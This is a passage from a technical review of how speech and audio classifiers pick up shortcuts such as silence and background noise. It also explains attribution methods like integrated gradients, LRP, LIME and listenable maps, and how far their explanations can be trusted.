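A high score on silence proves that the recordings contain information about the label outside the speech. It does not prove that a classifier trained on full recordings uses that information, because the score comes from a different classifier, which was trained only on silence. Even classifiers trained on the same recordings vary in what they pick up. On the UA-Speech segments without speech, Schu and colleagues' fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 classified 97.6% of speakers correctly. When they left the encoder unchanged and trained only the small classifier after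 it, accuracy was 58.3%.

In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that classifiers trained on the Pitt corpus can learn more than its background noise. They trained classifiers on the original recordings and on several processed versions, then tested them on 56 recordings that another team had made of the same picture task. The classifier trained on the original, noisy recordings did best, with an average F1 of 0.74 across the two classes. If it had learned only the noise in the Pitt corpus, it should have failed on the other team's recordings, unless they had a similar difference in noise between the classes.

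Part of the advantage came from the match between training and test audio, since the second collection was also unprocessed. With each of the five noise reduction methods they tried, Sun and colleagues got better results when they applied it to both collections than when they applied it only to the training data. With only 56 test recordings, small differences between classifiers mean little.

Sun and colleagues also found that noise reduction did not lower the score within the Pitt corpus, but in Liu and colleagues' study, accuracy on full recordings fell from 97.2% to 82%. The results may differ because Sun and colleagues kept their encoder unchanged, while Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs. The UA-Speech results suggest that fine-tuning can make a classifier much more sensitive to background noise.

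Silence can also carry legitimate information. People with dementia often hesitate and search for words, so a doctor might reasonably pay attention to their pauses. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* reports that including silence improved AUC by 10 to 15% in distinguishing people with dementia from people without it. Adding milder impairment as a third class reduced the benefit to between 0 and 2%, probably because people with mild impairment and people with dementia hesitate in similar ways.

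A researcher who finds that silence predicts a diagnosis still has to separate the effect of the pauses' timing from the effect of the noise in them. Replacing each pause with artificial silence of the same length would keep the timing and remove the noise.

### The length of silence in synthetic speech data

In some data, a model can use timing as a shortcut. ASVspoof 2019 is a standard collection for training and testing detectors of synthetic speech. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann et al., 2021) reports that the genuine recordings in this collection have much longer silences at the beginning and end than many of the synthetic ones. Developers of speech synthesis programs usually trim silence from their training data, so the output tends to start immediately.

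Müller and colleagues trained a small network on only the length of the silence before the first word in each recording. It reached an accuracy of 85% and an EER of 15.1%. About 90% of the test recordings are synthetic, so always answering "synthetic" would beat the network's accuracy. The EER is therefore more useful here, and random scores would give an EER of 50%.

The researchers then tested three larger networks that worked from the sound itself. With complete recordings, their EERs were between 5.9% and 8.3%. When the networks had only trimmed recordings or random 2.4-second excerpts, their EERs rose to between 19% and 29%, worse than the EER from silence length alone. The researchers also trained a network on complete recordings and trimmed only the test data, and its EER rose from 7.35% to 35.32%.

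Müller and colleagues object to the length of the silence as a cue, because it reflects how people prepared the collection. They don't object to the use of silence in general. Real silence contains faint sounds from the room and the microphone that a synthesis program may reproduce badly, and such errors are a fair sign that a recording is synthetic.

This shortcut can still make a detector appear to improve to someone who doesn't know about it. In *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector from five small classifiers, each trained to recognise one known flaw in synthetic speech. It had an EER of 19.76% on ASVspoof 2019. They then deliberately added a sixth classifier that used only the lengths of silences, and the EER dropped to about 12%.

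### Training and testing with and without silence

As with the changed backgrounds in SpurAudio, a large drop in performance after trimming only the test data may mean only that the recordings became harder to classify. Elabid and Arar tested this in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (November 2026) by training classifiers with and without silence and testing each one both ways. They kept all of WavLM's parameters fixed and trained only the small classifier after it. They trimmed sound at the beginning and end of a recording if it was more than 40 decibels quieter than the loudest part.

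WavLM Base has 12 main layers, and Elabid and Arar trained classifiers on the output of each one separately. Layer 4 gave these EERs on ASVspoof 2019:

| | Tested with silence | Tested without silence |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with silence | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| Trained without silence | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming the test recordings raised the EER by 6.27 percentage points for the classifier trained with silence, but by only 0.62 points for the classifier trained without it. If trimming had simply made the recordings harder, both should have suffered about equally. The difference between the two changes is

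$$(5.99 - 5.37) - (7.75 - 1.48) = -5.65$$

Statisticians call this an interaction. Its 95% confidence interval is −6.55 to −4.78, and the interaction was clearly negative at every layer. The classifiers trained with silence had therefore learned to depend on it. Testing them on silence alone could not have established this.

Elabid and Arar also found that a simple linear model could predict the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer, accounting for roughly 74% of its variation. But the classifiers depended on this information to very different degrees. Trimming the silence from the test recordings raised the EER by about 6 points for classifiers trained with silence on layer 4, and by up to 20 points for those trained on layer 1.

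Silence can affect the results when researchers rank an encoder's layers to find out where it represents the signs of synthetic speech. Elabid and Arar ranked the layers once with silence in both the training and test data, and once without it in either. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.58. Of the 66 pairs of layers, 14 switched order.

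The first two layers changed most. Layer 1 fell from sixth place to last as its EER rose from 3.15% to 15.97%, and layer 2 fell from fifth to tenth. Layer 5 was best with or without trimming. With a stricter threshold of 15 decibels, layer 6 became the best and tau fell to about 0.4. However, trimming at that threshold removed more than half of a typical genuine recording, probably including some quiet speech.

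The results were different on In-the-Wild, a collection of genuine and synthetic recordings of public figures, where the synthetic recordings tend to have the longer opening silence. A classifier trained only on silence lengths from ASVspoof 2019 therefore performed at or below chance there. For classifiers on layers 6, 8 and 9, removing silence from the ASVspoof training data lowered the EER on In-the-Wild by 2.5 to 5.4 points, even when the test recordings still included their silence. The same change had made results worse on ASVspoof 2019.

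### Audio-language models without the audio

Audio-language models such as Qwen2-Audio answer questions about recordings. They can sometimes answer from the wording of the question or from the spoken words, without using the sound of the voice. Researchers test for this by removing the audio or replacing it with a transcript.

In *All That Glitters Is Not Audio*, Foo, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks with and without the recordings. One question, which asked for the source of a "moo" sound, can be answered without listening. Averaged over the models, accuracy without audio was 60 to 72% of accuracy with audio. These percentages overstate how much the models can answer without audio, because random guessing also gets some answers right. The last column corrects for this by comparing how far each score was above the score expected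 from guessing.

| Benchmark | With audio | Without audio | Guessing | Share of accuracy kept | Share of the lead over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 25.0% | 65% | 45% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 25.0% | 61% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 50.0% | 36.0% | 25.9% | 72% | 42% |

The true figure for MMAR may be lower still. According to *Robustness assessment of large audio language models in multiple-choice evaluation* (2025), 17.1% of its questions have only two options, which makes guessing easier. Comparisons with guessing can also be misleading. In the same paper, language models that cannot process sound outperformed one audio-language model on both MMAU and MMAR. *ESCUCHA* (2026), a Spanish benchmark, has a similar weakness. A language model without audio got 41% of its questions right, compared with 23% for guessing.

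Some researchers replace the recording with silence instead of leaving it out. In *Measuring Audio's Impact on Correctness* (2025), models averaged 49.8% on MMAU when given 30 seconds of silence. Foo and colleagues avoided this method because silence can itself change a model's answers. *Mizar* (2026) reports that a small model's MMAU accuracy fell by 8.2 points with silence and by 9.2 points with an unrelated recording.

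When a model's accuracy drops only slightly without audio, the benchmark may be easy to answer from text, or the model may have done poorly even with the audio. On the medical recordings in *MedMosaic* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 60.5% to 38.1% without audio, while Audio Flamingo 3's fell only from 24.1% to 21.0%. Audio Flamingo 3 had answered few questions correctly with the recordings, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

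### Keeping the words and removing the voice

Removing all the audio removes the words along with the voice, so the result can't show whether a model uses the voice. A transcript keeps the words, but how well a model should do with one depends on the task. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a case where the words shouldn't help, because people with and without pain read standard sentences aloud. A classifier that used the words had an AUC of 0.49, about the same as guessing, while one that used measurements of the voice reached 0.62.

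*Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models recognise emotions. When the words and the voice expressed the same emotion, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 38.8% of the time with only a transcript. Adding the recording raised its accuracy by 1.4 points, to 40.2%. When actors spoke neutral sentences with different emotions, its accuracy from the recordings was 34.9%.

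To interpret such scores, Chen and colleagues calculated the accuracy that a model would have if its answers stayed the same overall but fell on random clips. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that name emotion $i$ and $q_i$ is the share of clips with that label, this baseline is

$$\sum_i p_i q_i$$

For the neutral sentences it was 12.8%, so the model was using the voice to some extent. When only the transcripts of those sentences were provided, the right answer was always "neutral". Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that answer almost every time, so its score and the baseline were both 96.6%.

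A model can also do better with a transcript than with a recording. On a dialect speech task in *SEABED* (2026), a benchmark of Southeast Asian speech, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 82% with the transcript and 59% with audio, because the difficulty was in recognising the words, which the transcript provided. On sentences whose meaning depends on how someone says them, it did better with audio, scoring 54.5% compared with 14.9% with an accurate transcript.

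*Beyond the Transcript* (Peng, Nuchged and Yao, 2026) uses two comparisons that keep the words the same. The first compares a model's accuracy on the original recording with its accuracy on a computer voice reading the transcript. The second measures the benefit of giving the model the recording in addition to the transcript. The first can mislead because a computer voice may be harder or easier for a model to process, and the second because a model may be bad at combining text with sound. Since these flaws are different, a benefit that appears in both comparisons probably comes from the original voice or background.

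Tests of 19 open models and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed that some models use the voice much more than others. For questions about the whole recording, such as who is speaking or with what emotion, the original recording improved the open models' accuracy by an average of 9.8 points over the computer voice and 8.0 points over the transcript. Gemini improved by 27.7 and 23.8 points. For questions about details, such as which word the speaker stressed, the open models gained about 3 points and Gemini more than 22.

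Peng and colleagues also looked inside two of the open models. In Gemma-4 12B, they trained a simple classifier on the output of an early layer to tell which of two stretches of speech had the higher pitch, and it was right 97.9% of the time. The model itself answered the same question correctly only 49.4% of the time, no better than guessing. As with silence in WavLM, the information was in the network, but the output did not depend on it.

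Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, tested whether voice agents, which carry out requests by phone, act differently depending on how a call sounds. Mangla kept the words the same but changed the tone of voice or the background so that the correct action changed too. He measured how much better each system did with the audio than with a transcript, and compared that improvement with the result for a speech recogniser connected to a text-only language model. Only 11 of the 23 systems did significantly better than this baseline. Most of the calls used synthetic voices, so the results may differ for real callers. In one call, a customer agreed to have a utility service disconnected while a medical monitor beeped in the background. All four leading systems identified the monitor when asked, but three of them scheduled the disconnection.

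## Which part of a recording drove the decision?

Removing the speech from a whole collection can show that a shortcut exists. An engineer debugging one clip of "three" that was classified as "tree" needs to find the part of that clip that led to the error. Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to one output. Most come from computer vision, where the parts are pixels.

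*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes attribution as dividing up a single prediction relative to a chosen reference. This differs from a causal effect, which is how much the output would change if someone altered the recording. Gradient methods measure causal effects only under assumptions that rarely hold, so an engineer should treat an attribution as a suggestion about what to test.

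### Gradients and the choice of baseline

Gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each input value. A program runs the clip through the network, picks the logit $z_c$ of one class and works backwards through the layers to calculate

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

where $x_i$ is one input value, such as the energy in one cell of the spectrogram. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the parameters. A single pass gives the scores for every cell, so the method is fast, but as Fucci, Gaido and colleagues note in *SPES* (2024), gradients can be unstable and sensitive to noise.

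A gradient also measures only the effect of tiny changes to one input. Suppose the logit for "three" rises by 1 for each unit of high-frequency energy until the energy reaches 3 units, and then stays level. In a clip with 5 units, a tiny change in that energy doesn't affect the logit, so the saliency is zero, even though removing all of the energy would lower the logit by 3.

Integrated gradients deal with this by starting from a baseline input $x'$, often silence, and moving in small steps towards the real clip $x$. The program calculates the gradient at each step, averages the results and multiplies by the total change in the input:

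$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial z_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 from 0 to 3 and 0 from 3 to 5, so its average is 0.6. Multiplying by the change in input gives $0.6 \times 5 = 3$, which is the difference between the model's outputs for the clip and the baseline. With many inputs, the scores add up to $z_c(x) - z_c(x')$.

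If the baseline had 3 units of energy, the same clip would get a score of 0. Both scores are correct, but they compare the clip to different baselines. In a waveform, a baseline of zeros is silence. But many systems shift and scale their spectrograms so that zero is the recording's average energy, which makes a spectrogram of zeros a steady, featureless sound.

### Passing relevance back through the layers

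Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with an amount of relevance at the output, such as the logit of the chosen class. It divides this among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to what each one contributed, and repeats the division until it reaches the input. Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, give the rule as

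$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ contributed to neuron $j$ in the layer above. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 1 and 3, the first gets 2 and the second gets 6. If the first input also gets 1.5 from another neuron, its total is 3.5.

Negative contributions can inflate the shares. If the inputs contributed 3 and −1, their shares are 12 and −4. If they contributed 3 and −2.9, the shares are 240 and −232, which still add up to 8 but are useless as a guide to importance. Practical versions change the rule to prevent this, and Fucci and colleagues warn that the results depend on which rule the user picks.

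### Removing parts of the input

Perturbation methods need no access to the inside of the network. The simplest, called ablation, occlusion or leave-one-out, silences one part of the clip at a time and measures how far the probability of class $k$ falls:

$$r_i = p_k(x) - p_k(x \setminus x_i)$$

Silencing one part at a time fails when two parts carry the same information. Suppose someone says "turn it up, make it louder", and the model gives "increase" a probability of 0.95 as long as the recording contains either "up" or "louder", but only 0.15 when both are silenced. Silencing either word alone doesn't change the probability, so both words get a score of zero.

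LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, silences random combinations of parts. It then fits a simple linear model to the results:

$$\min_{w}\ \sum_n \pi_n\Big(p_k(x_n) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i m_{ni}\Big)^2$$

In version $n$ of the clip, $m_{ni}$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is silent. The weight $\pi_n$ is larger for versions closer to the original, and the fitted $w_i$ are the attributions. If all four combinations of "up" and "louder" have equal weight, each word gets an attribution of 0.40. SHAP, a related method that averages a part's effect over every order of adding the parts, also gives each word 0.40.

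Perturbation methods take time because every altered version of a recording requires another run of the model. Fucci and colleagues consider them more stable than gradient methods. However, they use recordings with parts missing, and the model's training data may not have included any like that.

### Why "tree" and not "three"?

All these methods explain one number, and for an error the choice of that number matters. In the first section's example, a clip of "three" got logits of 3.2 for "tree" and 2.9 for "three". Suppose an attribution method divides them as follows:

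| Part of the clip | Logit for "tree" | Logit for "three" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening consonant | 0.6 | 0.1 | +0.5 |
| "r" | 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Vowel | 1.8 | 1.9 | −0.1 |
| Total | 3.2 | 2.9 | +0.3 |

An explanation of the logit for "tree" would highlight the vowel, which "tree" and "three" share. The difference column shows that the opening consonant caused the error. If the contributions add up, removing that consonant would leave 2.6 for "tree" and 2.8 for "three", and the model would correctly output "three".

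The engineer applies the attribution method to $z_{\text{wrong}} - z_{\text{right}}$ instead of a single logit. This difference equals $\log(p_{\text{wrong}}/p_{\text{right}})$, so the scores of other classes don't affect it. With gradient saliency, the engineer has to subtract the two gradients before taking the absolute value.

Explanations of why a model gave one output instead of another are called contrastive. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) introduced them for models that predict the next word, and Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *The Unheard Alternative*, adapted them to speech. They studied systems that translate English speech into languages such as French, which may require a masculine or feminine form for a word like "curious". They hid random patches of the spectrogram and recorded how the probabilities of the chosen form $t$ and the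 alternative $f$ changed. With a tilde for the altered clip, the usual score is

$$\big(p_t - \tilde p_t\big) - \big(p_f - \tilde p_f\big)$$

Suppose the probabilities are 0.60 and 0.01, and hiding a patch halves both. The patch gets a high score of 0.295, although it has no bearing on the choice of gender. Conti and colleagues therefore used a relative score, which starts from the chosen form's share of the two probabilities:

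$$q = \frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f}$$

A patch's score is $q - \tilde q$, which is how much hiding the patch lowers that share. The score is zero for the same patch. In a classifier, $q$ depends only on the difference between the two logits, so explaining that difference also avoids the problem.

On the French data, heatmaps from the usual score had a correlation of 0.93 with non-contrastive heatmaps, compared with 0.33 for those from the relative score. When Conti and colleagues hid the 5% of the spectrogram that the relative score ranked highest, over 70% of the feminine forms became masculine, excluding clips where the damage made the system produce some other word. Only about 30% of masculine forms became feminine. Conti and colleagues suggest that the system may use the masculine by default, in which case there would be no masculine cue to hide, but they did not test this.

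A study of synthetic speech detectors shows why a map for one class can mislead. *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) uses Grad-CAM, which combines the activation maps $A_k$ of a late convolutional layer, each weighted by the average gradient $a_k$ of the chosen logit over that map:

$$\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k a_k A_k\Big)$$

The researchers made one map for "genuine" and another for "synthetic" and matched both to the speech sounds in the clip. Both maps can be active for the same utterance, whether the utterance is genuine or synthetic.

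Contrasts also work for audio-language models, where several words may express the same answer. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) combines the logits of the words for each of two opposite answers and takes the difference $m$. The attribution of an internal feature $f_j$ is then

$$f_j \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_j}$$

### What changes when the picture is a spectrogram

Moving a dog higher in a photograph doesn't change what it is, but moving a pattern higher in a spectrogram raises its frequency and can turn one vowel into another. Moving the pattern to the right only makes the sound later.

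Objects in a photograph hide what is behind them, so a pixel usually belongs to one object, but sounds add together. *Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* (2020) points out that one cell of a spectrogram can contain energy from several sources, so blanking it removes a little of each. A single sound can also occupy separate parts of the spectrogram, as a sung note does when it appears as a stack of stripes with gaps between them.

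Working on the waveform avoids the spectrogram, but at 16,000 samples a second, the score for a single sample means little. In a 2025 conference tutorial, *Explaining Speech Classification Models with Feature Attribution*, Shen shows a common remedy with wav2vec 2.0. The encoder's first layers turn every 320 samples into one frame, or 50 frames a second, and the tutorial's code combines the scores within each word. Positive and negative scores within a word can cancel out, so parts of a word with a low total may still have mattered.

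Fucci and colleagues designed SPES to keep more detail. The program groups neighbouring cells with similar energy into patches, so that a patch tends to follow the shape of a sound. It does this at three sizes, hides random sets of patches and measures the change $r_n$ in the output each time. If $M_n$ is 0 for hidden cells and 1 for the rest, the score of each cell is the average change over the times it was hidden:

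$$S = \frac{\sum_n r_n (1 - M_n)}{\sum_n (1 - M_n)}$$

Even a detailed heatmap is hard to read by eye, because the viewer must know what the sounds look like. In *Echoes of Phonetics* (2025), Fucci, Gaido and colleagues ran SPES on a speech recogniser and instead measured how often the top 3% of cells covered the frequencies that phoneticians consider important. For vowels, these are mainly the first two formants, the strongest resonances of the mouth and throat. In men's speech, the top cells covered the first formant 71.4% of the time and the fourth only 28.9%. In women's speech, the figures were 64.8% and 29.1%.

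Consonants varied more. The top cells covered the strongest frequency in the burst of a "t" 72.5% of the time for men and 78.7% for women. For the "th" in words like "three", the figures were 23.4% and 17.6%, probably because its noise is spread thinly over many frequencies. The recogniser had transcribed every analysed sentence perfectly, so a missing bright patch on "th" is normal even when the model gets the word right, and it does not show what caused an error.

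Another approach uses the network's own attention weights, which determine how much each output word draws on each time frame. Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Attention*, give more influence to attention heads, the units that compute these weights, when they concentrate on a few frames. With $T$ frames and attention weights $a_t$, a head's influence is

$$w = \left(1 - \frac{-\sum_t a_t \log a_t}{\log T}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

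where $\tau$ is a setting that the user chooses. A head that attends to one frame gets 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly gets 0. The method then combines the heads across layers. On the speech recogniser Whisper, its mismatch with the effects of random perturbations was 0.45 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.60 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for LIME. Ranjan and colleagues call these measures proxies and recommend the method as an aid to auditing, not a guarantee.

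### AudioMNIST and the pitch hypothesis

An early study by Becker and colleagues shows how to form an explanation from a heatmap and then test it. They recorded 60 people saying each digit from 0 to 9 in English 50 times, and named the dataset AudioMNIST. Using recordings from 12 speakers of each sex, they trained and tested an image recognition network that classified speakers as male or female from spectrograms. It was 95.87% accurate on speakers who were not in the training data.

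LRP placed most of the relevance at low frequencies. The researchers suspected that the network was using the fundamental frequency, which listeners hear as pitch, and the harmonics just above it. To test this, they rescaled the frequency axis of the test spectrograms by factors of 1.5 and 0.66, so that men's voices had roughly the pitch and harmonic spacing of women's, and vice versa. Accuracy fell to 20.3%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, because the network now assigned most clips to the opposite sex.

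This is much stronger evidence than the heatmap, because a general loss of sound quality would have pushed accuracy towards 50%. But it does not isolate pitch, because stretching the whole axis also moves the formants, which differ between men and women too. Separating the two would require shifting one while keeping the other in place.

The heatmaps were less helpful for the digits. The same spectrogram gave different maps for the two tasks, as it should, but Becker and colleagues could not connect the highlighted areas to particular speech sounds.

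They also trained networks on the waveform. When they set 1% of the samples to zero, accuracy on digits fell from 92.53% to 92% for samples chosen at random, 85% for the loudest samples and 77% for those with the most relevance. This suggests that nearly half of the drop from zeroing the most relevant samples came from picking loud ones. The researchers suggested that the network might rely on the overall shape of the waveform, but left this for later work.

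### Silencing words and changing the voice

For a voice command, words are more natural units than cells or samples. Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, used a speech recogniser to find where each word starts and ends. They then silenced words one at a time, or in 1,000 random combinations for LIME. One of their models, a version of wav2vec 2.0, labels commands for a home assistant with an action, an object and a location. For "Turn up the bedroom heat", it got all three right, and the words received these scores:

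| Output | Turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

Most of these scores are as expected, but "the" scores slightly higher than "turn" for the action. Neighbouring words run together in speech, so silencing "the" may also remove the end of "up".

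Averages over many clips can point to errors. In the test set, the word "pause" contributed to the correct action "deactivate", but also to the wrong action "decrease". An engineer could look for commands with "pause" that the model gets wrong.

To study features that affect the whole clip, Pastor and colleagues made a set $\tilde X$ of altered versions and averaged the fall in probability:

$$r = \frac{1}{|\tilde X|}\sum_{\tilde x \in \tilde X}\big(p_k(x) - p_k(\tilde x)\big)$$

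They shifted the pitch by up to five semitones, changed the duration by up to 45%, added white noise and simulated echo in rooms of different sizes. For the bedroom command, noise had a score of 0.60 for the location and 0.29 for the object. These scores depend on how large the changes are. The strongest noise was almost as loud as the speech, and weaker noise would have given lower scores.

An emotion recognition model gave "happy" a probability of 0.95 for a clip of an actor saying "It's really romantic" while laughing. Lowering the pitch by half a semitone, or about 3%, reduced the probability to 0.33, and a drop of five semitones reduced it to 0.02. The average score was 0.82 for lowering the pitch but only 0.26 for raising it, so damage from the processing is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The model was also sensitive to pitch across 50 clips it labelled "happy", but speaking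 rate mattered more for 50 "sad" clips.

Silencing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability of the home assistant's action by 0.64 on average, compared with 0.30 for random rankings. Pastor and colleagues point out that this test resembles the method it evaluates, since both silence parts of the clip. They also asked 35 people, most of them experienced in machine learning, to rate the explanations' plausibility from 1 to 4. The average rating was 3.13 for English commands and 3.37 for Italian ones.

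Pastor and colleagues don't score pauses or the sound before and after the words, because they assume that these parts don't affect the output. That may be reasonable for home commands, but if a model relies on the silence in the Pitt corpus or ASVspoof, its explanation would still contain only words. Scoring each pause as its own segment would fix this. Pastor and colleagues also warn that word scores may be of little use for speaker or language identification.

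They also explained only the class the model chose. To explain an error, an engineer can silence the same words and measure how the difference between the logits for the wrong and right classes changes.

### Switching sound sources on and off

Silencing a word also silences the noise behind it, so word scores can't show whether the classifier relied on the voice or on a background hum. *audioLIME* (Haunschmid, Manilow and Widmer, 2020) applies LIME to sound sources instead of words. A separation program first splits a song into parts such as vocals, drums and bass, and each part is divided into stretches of time. AudioLIME then mixes random combinations of these pieces (16,384 per explanation in the paper's tests), runs the classifier on each mix and fits LIME's linear model to the results. The explanation consists of the pieces with the highest weights, which can be played back.

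The test used two music taggers and 100 songs. If an explanation contains what the tagger used, its top-ranked pieces alone should produce the same tag as the full song. These pieces did so more often than randomly chosen pieces or the top pieces from SLIME, an earlier method that cuts the spectrogram into rectangles. In one song tagged "female vocalist", the top three pieces were all of a woman singing.

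AudioLIME can only separate the sources that its separation program supports, and the program may leave traces of one source in another. For speech, an engineer could separate the voice from the background. In the invented example of the angry and calm clips, Model B should give the same answer when it receives only the hum.

### Explanations one can listen to

Parekh, Parekh and colleagues (2022), in *Listen to Interpret*, removed the need to know the sources in advance. Their method, L2I, first learns a dictionary of typical sound patterns from the training data with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a spectrogram $X$ as a product of two matrices without negative values:

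$$X \approx WH$$

Each column of $W$ is a pattern of frequencies, and the matching row of $H$ gives its strength at each moment. The researchers then train a second network, the interpreter, on the classifier's hidden layers. Its output has to serve as $H$, so that it can rebuild the sound, and it must also reproduce the classifier's decision. If $h_k$ is the overall strength of pattern $k$ in a clip and $\theta_{ck}$ its weight for class $c$, the relevance of the pattern is

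$$r_k = \frac{h_k\,\theta_{ck}}{\max_l |h_l\,\theta_{cl}|}$$

L2I keeps the patterns above a threshold and turns them back into sound. A spectrogram records how strong each frequency is but not its phase (where the wave is in its cycle), so L2I uses the phase from the original recording.

On ESC-50, a set of 2,000 clips in 50 classes of environmental sound, the interpreter's top class matched the classifier's in 65.7% of clips. In the other third, the interpreter's audio may not explain the classifier's decision. Removing patterns with a relevance above 0.1 lowered the probability of the chosen class by a median of 0.113, while removing random patterns had almost no effect. On street recordings from New York, fifteen listeners preferred L2I to SLIME for music, dogs and alarms, preferred SLIME for machinery impact sounds, and had no clear preference for the other classes.

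Paissan, Ravanelli and Subakan (2024), in *Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers*, dropped the dictionary. Their method, L-MAC, trains a network to produce a mask $M$ over the spectrogram, with values near 1 for cells to keep and near 0 for cells to hide. If $f$ is the classifier, $y$ its own output and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is small when the classifier confidently outputs $y$, the training minimises

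$$\lambda_{\text{in}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f(M \odot X),\,y\big) - \lambda_{\text{out}}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f((1-M)\odot X),\,y\big) + R(M)$$

The first term rewards masks that keep enough sound for the classifier to give the same output. The second rewards masks that remove too little sound for the classifier to give that output from the removed part alone, and $R$ favours small masks. Because $y$ is the classifier's output rather than the true label, L-MAC can also explain errors. It applies the mask to the full spectrogram before the mel scale compresses it, so the result can be turned back into sound.

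In one test, Paissan and colleagues mixed speech into the ESC-50 clips and ran the classifier on only the part that each method had highlighted:

| Method | Same class from the highlighted part | Average mask value |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 11% | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 16% | 0.01 |
| L2I | 18% | 0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 25% | below 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM | 73% | 0.22 |
| L-MAC | 83% | 0.05 |

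Gradient saliency, SHAP and integrated gradients kept so little sound that their low scores are no surprise. The comparison with Grad-CAM is more informative, since L-MAC did better with a much smaller mask. But unlike the other methods, L-MAC trains on almost exactly what this test measures.

Fifteen listeners rated, from 0 to 100, how well each explanation matched the part of the recording that belonged to the predicted class. On examples from L2I's website, the basic version of L-MAC averaged 59 and L2I averaged 55. On five new recordings, L-MAC averaged 64 and L2I averaged 51. Listeners give higher ratings to clean, recognisable sounds. If a classifier outputs "dog" because of a hum, an accurate explanation would be the hum, but listeners would give it a low rating.

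*Listenable Maps for Zero-Shot Audio Classifiers* (2024) extends L-MAC to models that choose among classes described in words. By 2026, researchers also had a version of L-MAC that produces the waveform directly. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), which deals with detecting disease in poultry, compares that version with L2I, audioLIME and a method for coughs.

With L-MAC, the classifier may give a different output when it receives only the explanation, because training encourages the same output but can't guarantee it. *AnomSep* (November 2026) addresses this weakness in a detector of unusual sounds. It calculates the anomaly score directly from the audio it offers as the explanation, so the explanation alone always produces the same score. An engineer with an existing classifier would have to replace it, because the detector must be built around the explanation.

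Listening to hundreds of explanations takes time, so *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) uses other models to do it. Its program silences everything except the most important stretches of each clip. Six audio-language models then describe what remains, and a text model summarises the descriptions for each class in five concepts. This method can only find sounds that the audio-language models can recognise and describe.

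According to *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (2026), most audio explanations still only identify which parts of the input mattered. They can show that the start of "three" affected the decision, but not whether the network represented it as a "t", as a burst of noise or as something with no name in phonetics.

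## How far can these attributions be trusted?

Different attribution methods can give different explanations of the same recording. In *Visualizing Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022), Markert, Parracone and colleagues applied gradient saliency, LRP and SHAP to the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. At each moment, its input is a list of 26 numbers that describe the shape of the spectrum, from the broad outline to the fine detail. For one spoken sentence, LRP gave most of the relevance to the first ten numbers. Saliency highlighted numbers at the start of the list and some near the end, while SHAP spread its scores evenly over all 26 but concentrated them at certain times. Markert and colleagues preferred LRP because it was fast and detailed, but they could not tell which explanation was right because nobody knew which inputs the recogniser used.

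An attribution method is reliable if repeating it under similar conditions gives the same answer. It is valid if the parts of the input it highlights determine the model's output. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, a program that always highlighted the loudest tenth of a second would be perfectly reliable, but its answer would not depend on the model.

### Nine versions of one classifier

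In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed, which determines the random choices made in training. The tasks were identifying a speaker's gender, identifying which of 40 people was speaking, and labelling home-assistant commands with an action, an object and a location. For each task, they then used saliency, integrated gradients, LIME and ablation to explain the nine models' outputs for the same test clips.

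For each pair of models, they calculated how much the most important inputs overlapped. If $T_i(n)$ is the 20% of inputs with the highest scores for model $i$ on clip $n$, the inter-seed agreement over $N$ clips is

$$\text{ISA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_i(n)\cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

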